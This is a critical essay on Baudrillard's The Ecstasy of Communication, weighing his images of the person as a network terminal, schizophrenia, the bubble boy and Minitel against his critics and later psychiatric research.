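Baudrillard's discussion of lost secrets could seem nostalgic, but he denies this in the same chapter, saying that he wants only "to regain a space for the secret". Kellner made the same charge against an earlier essay, "Requiem for the Media", from the start of the 1970s. In that essay, Baudrillard argued that the mass media prevent communication, because communication requires that people can answer one another, and he described the posters and street talk of May 1968 as the real revolutionary media. Kellner saw in this a longing for face-to-face conversation, as though only talk in person were authentic and anything broadcast were debased. He objected that people can manipulate one another in person too, and that all communication is mediated, if only by language.

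Merrin reads the same essay as part of Baudrillard's career-long defence of symbolic exchange. Baudrillard modelled this exchange on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's account of the gift, in which giving creates a bond because the recipient has to respond. Merrin quotes a rule that Baudrillard drew from it: "what is given should never be returned immediately". A guest who hands back a present of equal value at the door has refused the relationship. This answers part of Kellner's objection, because by that rule a slow, thoroughly mediated letter is a better form of exchange than quick remarks in the street. It also explains why Baudrillard objects so strongly to instant replies.

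However, a person can hold a view consistently for forty years and still be nostalgic. Merrin grants that the position is conservative and hard to ground. Baldwin reports that in *Passwords* Baudrillard gave up the idea that economic exchange had replaced symbolic exchange, and said that the symbolic kind "has always been at the radical base of things". If so, there is no lost world to be nostalgic for, but the break he announced in the 1980s was also much smaller than he claimed, because gifts, challenges and secrets continued throughout.

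Baudrillard drew the contrast between speech and communication most sharply in "The Vanishing Point of Communication", a lecture that Merrin dates to 1992. He describes speaking as an act in which something can happen between two people, and communicating as an operation that the system performs well or badly. People in villages and families, he claims, never needed to communicate because they spoke. He compares modern communication to a motorway interchange, where cars pass without crossing one another's path. Meeting at a crossroads or exchanging glances is dangerous, and engineers have removed both the danger and the meeting.

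The history is poor, since Greeks and Romans studied the effects of speech on an audience in detail and paid teachers of rhetoric to explain them. The interchange is a better idea, and it corrects the argument about distance. In the 1988 book networks bring everything too close, while in the lecture they also keep people permanently apart. Baudrillard argues that a spectator can cross the distance to a stage by climbing on to it, but no one can climb into a television. The screen is therefore both nearer than the stage and further away, a description that fits a video call with someone on another continent.

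His last example is the *Minitel rose*, the erotic message services on France's Minitel terminals. He says people meet on the screen, talk on the telephone, meet in person, and then go back to the screen because it was more exciting. He gives no evidence for the final step, and he doesn't mention the couples who stopped using the terminal after meeting in person.

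## The person as a terminal of networks

"We no longer exist as playwrights or actors", Baudrillard writes in the first chapter, "but as terminals of multiple networks". A playwright decides what happens on a stage, and an actor performs it for an audience. A terminal is an end point of a network that receives and sends signals, and in the 1980s it could do little else. A Minitel, for example, relied on a computer at the other end of the line to do most of the processing. The image therefore suggests a person who is always busy but never the author of anything.

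### The astronaut and the pure screen

Two paragraphs earlier, the same person is in command. Private telematics puts each individual "in a position of perfect sovereignty" at the controls of a machine. Baudrillard compares this person to an astronaut whose capsule is an entire flat in orbit, with two rooms, a kitchen and a bathroom. But the astronaut is infinitely far from the home planet and has to keep up speed to avoid crashing into it.

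A person can be both a sovereign and a terminal, as real astronauts were when they worked the switches while doctors on the ground monitored their pulse. Someone who sets the heating from the sofa controls the radiator but depends on a telephone line somebody else owns. Baudrillard also calls the machine "hypothetical", which suggests that the person's control may be partly imaginary.

The chapter first describes a person infinitely far from everything, but by the end he has no distance left, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Baudrillard reaches the second through "metaphors drawn from pathology", giving each age its own illness. Hysteria, in which the body acts out a person's conflicts, belonged to the age of the stage, and paranoia to the age of organisation, a rigid and jealous world. Networks bring a new form of schizophrenia, in which the sufferer is terrified because everything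 comes too close and enters him. He can no longer find the limits of his own being and becomes "a pure screen".

A person can be far from events and too close to them at once. Someone alone in a flat who reads about ten disasters before breakfast is a long way from all of them but can't shut them out. However, Baudrillard never explains how the calm astronaut turns into the terrified schizophrenic. He also attributes terror to a person he describes as a screen, which is odd if nobody is behind the screen to feel it.

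Baudrillard calls the comparison with schizophrenia a metaphor, but he also uses it to dispute the medical view of the illness. He says the schizophrenic is in absolute proximity to reality, rather than out of touch with it as people generally claim. This is a claim about the illness itself, and clinical work gives reason to doubt it.

In *"Negative Symptoms", Schizophrenia, and the Self* (2003), the psychologist Louis Sass describes schizophrenia as a disturbance in people's relation to themselves. Most people walk and talk without attending to how they do it. In schizophrenia, according to Sass, these background processes become objects of attention, so a person's own thoughts and movements start to feel foreign. He calls this hyperreflexivity, and it comes with a weakened sense of being the one who has the experience. One patient described being "simply there" but "without being present".

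McGilchrist (1995), in *It's not so much thinking out what to do, it's the doing*, a review of two of Sass's books, stresses that this excess of self-consciousness pushes reality away. For one patient, even sitting down had become uncertain. McGilchrist also describes what Sass calls "double book-keeping", in which a woman who apparently believes she is the Queen Mother still queues for her lunch on the ward. She keeps two accounts of the world and knows which one to act on when she wants to eat, which a pure screen couldn't do.

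Baudrillard's image of the person as a terminal would be familiar to some psychiatric patients. McGilchrist reports that people with schizophrenia often see themselves as machines, most commonly computers and cameras, and that one man thought he might be a photocopier. Sass tries to explain the experiences behind such statements, whereas Baudrillard describes everybody in very similar terms.

Sass's model is still in use, with revisions. Sass and Feyaerts (2023), in *Self-Disorder in Schizophrenia*, propose that hyperreflexivity connects otherwise contradictory symptoms. Nelson and Sass (2018), in *Varieties of Self Disorder*, allow that symptoms can shift with the situation and may sometimes be defensive, which doesn't fit Baudrillard's picture of a person who offers the world no resistance. His account is hardest to reconcile with Raballo, Henriksen and colleagues (2025), who report in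 *"Schizophrenia, Consciousness, and the Self" Twenty Years Later* that these disturbances of self-experience cluster specifically in schizophrenia and related conditions. If they do, they are not the general condition of people who live with screens.

Sass also compares modern art and thought to schizophrenia, but for a reason opposite to Baudrillard's. He argues that modern culture resembles schizophrenia because it is too aware of itself. A tourist who keeps wondering how the holiday looks fits Sass's description better than Baudrillard's.

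### Copies of oneself

Someone much like that tourist appears in Baudrillard's second chapter as the "fractal subject". A fractal is a shape whose small parts repeat the whole, as each frond of a fern looks like a small fern. The fractal subject splits into miniature copies of himself, as a bacterium divides, until they fill his surroundings. Baudrillard writes that people used to fear resembling others and getting lost in a crowd, but now each person wants only to resemble himself and to "be on all movie screens at once".

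Baudrillard argues that nobody can picture a distant country once an aeroplane can reach it in twenty hours, or an absent person once communication makes that person immediately present. This seems backwards. People with a ticket to Sydney picture it more than people who will never go, and anyone waiting for a reply to a message spends a lot of time picturing the person they wrote to.

Baudrillard contradicts himself here too. The first chapter announced that the drama of alienation was over, yet the fractal subject is "alienated from oneself, from one's multiple clones". Perhaps he means a new kind of alienation, in which people can be separated only from copies of themselves. But this new kind doesn't require the existence of another person, which is what he valued in the old kind.

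He had given Maniquis a gentler account in the January 1985 conversation. He described a party that a television programme had organised in a disused New York hotel for three or four hundred people who each had an "image". The guests walked past one another and hardly looked. Baudrillard found this cold, but he didn't think they were unhappy, because they were playing at having an identity and didn't believe in it. He called such people "lower-definition individuals", borrowing from McLuhan's remarks on the television picture, and said they didn't necessarily suffer. This account is more plausible than the terror described in the book, at least for people who enjoy playing with an identity.

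Merrin (2021), in *Hyporeality, the Society of the Selfie and Identification Politics*, thinks that digital media have reversed the condition of the pure screen. He reads that passage as a portrait of the broadcast age, when a few organisations produced and everyone else received. Baudrillard died in March 2007, three months before the iPhone came out. Since then, Merrin argues, users have become the centres of their own media worlds, rather than nodes that the network overwhelms. They choose what comes in and send out their own material, so that the self now absorbs the world. His example is a smiling selfie that a teenager posted from Auschwitz in 2014, in which her face fills the picture and crowds out the camp.

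Merrin is right that Baudrillard's terminal produces very little, and that billions of people with cameras changed this. But the reversal is less complete than he suggests. The fractal subject already fills his surroundings with himself, so the selfie fits one chapter of the book even though it contradicts another. Merrin calls the reversal "Ptolemaic", which is apt but weakens his case. Ptolemy's astronomy described how the sky looks from the earth, but that does not show that the earth is at the centre. Similarly, every user of a social media feed seems to be at the centre of it. Merrin also tells of a model who in 2015 berated her followers because only fourteen of them had liked a post, and a person who depends that much on other people's signals is still a terminal.

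### The boy in the bubble

Baudrillard introduces artificial intelligence through the case of a sick child. The boy, whom he doesn't name, was David Vetter, a Texan who had no working immune system, lived in a sterile plastic chamber and died in 1984 at twelve. Baudrillard dwells on the boy's NASA space suit and on the mother who caressed her son through rubber gloves. "We are all bubble-children", he writes, and he expects people to live more and more in a vacuum, like frozen food.

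Baudrillard starts with the body. As machines grow cleverer, they purify the environment, and people rely less on their own antibodies. This weakens their defences, so they need the purified environment even more. He thinks progress in general works this way. People who give up their germs and their fantasies are left at the mercy of medicine and psychology respectively. Taken to its limit, the purification would eliminate human beings too, since a creature with passions and secretions is itself "a filthy little germ", and would leave only "the virus of sadness".

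He then extends the argument to the mind. He describes thought as "a kind of network of antibodies", a natural immune system that is under threat in the same way. He says a better system will replace it, a "cerebro-spinal bubble" without animal or metaphysical reflexes. People will be "thinking and reflecting in a vacuum", which he says artificial intelligence illustrates everywhere. He fears that people will lose a faculty because something outside them does its work more cleanly.

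The comparison has some force, because a student who has never had to answer an objection is easy to persuade, much as a body that has never been exposed to measles is easy to infect. But the boy is poor evidence for it. His doctors put him in the bubble because he already had no immune defences. Baudrillard writes that he was condemned to die as soon as he kissed his mother, but he died of a virus in bone marrow that doctors had transplanted from his sister to try to give him an immune system.

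The medicine in Baudrillard's example was trying to make the bubble unnecessary. Vaccines are a more successful case, because they are technical products that work by exercising the body's defences. Baudrillard considers only the bubble, but a machine that helps with thinking might act as a bubble for someone who copies its answer and as something closer to a vaccine for someone who argues with it.

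### Man or machine

Baudrillard (1988), in *Video World and Fractal Subject*, suggests why people might welcome being replaced by intelligent machines. He says they dream of clever machines because they secretly doubt their own intelligence, or because they have more of it than they can bear. Once they have handed thinking over to the machines, they can laugh at them, as they laugh at the politicians to whom they have given all the power. The machines offer "just a performance", and people would rather watch a performance of thought than think for themselves.

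This is funny and probably true of some people, but it leaves out the consequences, as the comparison with politicians shows. A voter who laughs at a minister still has to live under the minister's laws. Someone who acts on a machine's answer also has to live with the results, and the answer can be right even if we call it a performance.

The short text opens by asking, "Am I a Man or am I a machine?" Baudrillard answers that he is a man in reality and subjectively, but a machine "virtually and in fact". He argues that a factory worker is always a stranger to the machine, and that this alienation at least leaves the worker distinct from it. But new technologies form an integrated circuit with their users. He compares them to contact lenses and pacemakers, and says that an intelligent terminal creates "a structure of subordination (not alienation)". He asked the question again in the 1992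 lecture but left it undecided, wondering whether the result was a new type of freedom or servitude.

In the third chapter, Baudrillard looked for early examples of the person as a terminal among disabled people. Blind people playing torball, a ball game they follow by ear, seemed to him closer than the sighted to a "telepathic, telecommunicational universe". This is a strange reading of torball, because it is a competitive game between two teams, a kind he himself classes as hot.

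Sobchack most directly challenges the idea that technology simply becomes part of the body. She was answering Baudrillard's essay on *Crash*, a novel whose characters find car accidents arousing, and she thought he enjoyed its wounds far too much. Her own wound didn't feel like a new sexual organ. The pain and "the cold touch of technology on my flesh" distracted her from anything erotic. She admits she joked about her surgeon between operations, but only once the pain had passed and she was merely thinking about her leg.

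Baudrillard plainly doesn't enjoy the schizophrenic's terror, so part of her complaint doesn't apply to *The Ecstasy of Communication*, but her main point does. Devices seem to belong to the body as long as they work. Someone wearing a contact lens stops noticing it until grit gets under it, and then knows exactly which part is lens and which part is eye. Only the wearer controls a lens, while a terminal connects its user to a company that can change or close the service. "Subordination" is a good word for that, but the user is subordinate to the company more than to the machine.

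### A computer at home and 5,000 in Strasbourg

In 1985 Baudrillard didn't think most people wanted to be terminals. He told Maniquis that he could see a use for computers in the army, in science and among children, who play with them and don't look for meaning. His son had a computer and had written programs for it. Baudrillard called this "a kind of auto-communication" and added, "it's yourself you're receiving". There may be people at the other end, he said, but they don't really reply if a message changes nothing in their lives.

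This is a little hard on his son, because a boy who runs a faulty program learns something he didn't know when he wrote it, and people who are only talking to themselves rarely do. Baudrillard granted that many messages just check that somebody is there. He understood why lorry drivers would want that on the road but found it strange in people at home, though they can be lonely too.

Maniquis had asked about Strasbourg, where a regional newspaper had distributed 5,000 free Minitels to try out an electronic news-sheet. According to the *Le Monde* article reprinted with the interview, the news-sheet drew little interest. Then someone hacked the system, and soon thousands of people were writing to one another day and night under names such as "Wild Tigress". Widows, teenagers and cleaning ladies contacted people they would never have dared approach in the street. A semi-skilled worker writing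 as "Heart of Gold" found a life partner in "Daisy".

The article is breathless, and Maniquis allowed for some exaggeration. Even so, it supports Baudrillard's claim that people had little appetite for official services and contradicts his claim that they had no desire for the machine. He maintained that on Minitel "it's the network that makes them speak", but these users had taken over a network that was meant for something else. Maniquis compared their pseudonyms to names invented during the French Revolution, such as "Beetroot", before the authorities brought back saints' names. Baudrillard agreed that people left alone "do just anything", which is hard to reconcile with his idea of the person as a terminal.

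Later adoption was also mixed. *Le Monde* reported a plan for three million Minitels by 1986, but Hart counted fewer than half that many at the end of 1985. The system eventually far exceeded the target. Baudrillard had said that his view might be partial, because nobody could tell what would happen in five years.

Baudrillard's worry about connection has held up better than his doubts about demand. He was less concerned about anyone monitoring content than about the act of connecting a person, which "isn't innocuous". The word in Maniquis's French text is *brancher*, "to plug in", and *branché* also means "trendy". Baudrillard suspected that the system was a way of capturing empty words. In his view, people who took no part in politics must still want to speak, so someone gave them a device for it.

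Baudrillard treated connection and surveillance as separate matters, but on today's networks they rarely are. Merrin ends his article by arguing that what people post matters less to companies and governments than the signals their devices give off, which machines collect and sort to identify them. He compares the user to a laboratory animal, wired up and sending out its reactions. Baudrillard was therefore right to look past content, but the connection he worried about has become the means of surveillance.
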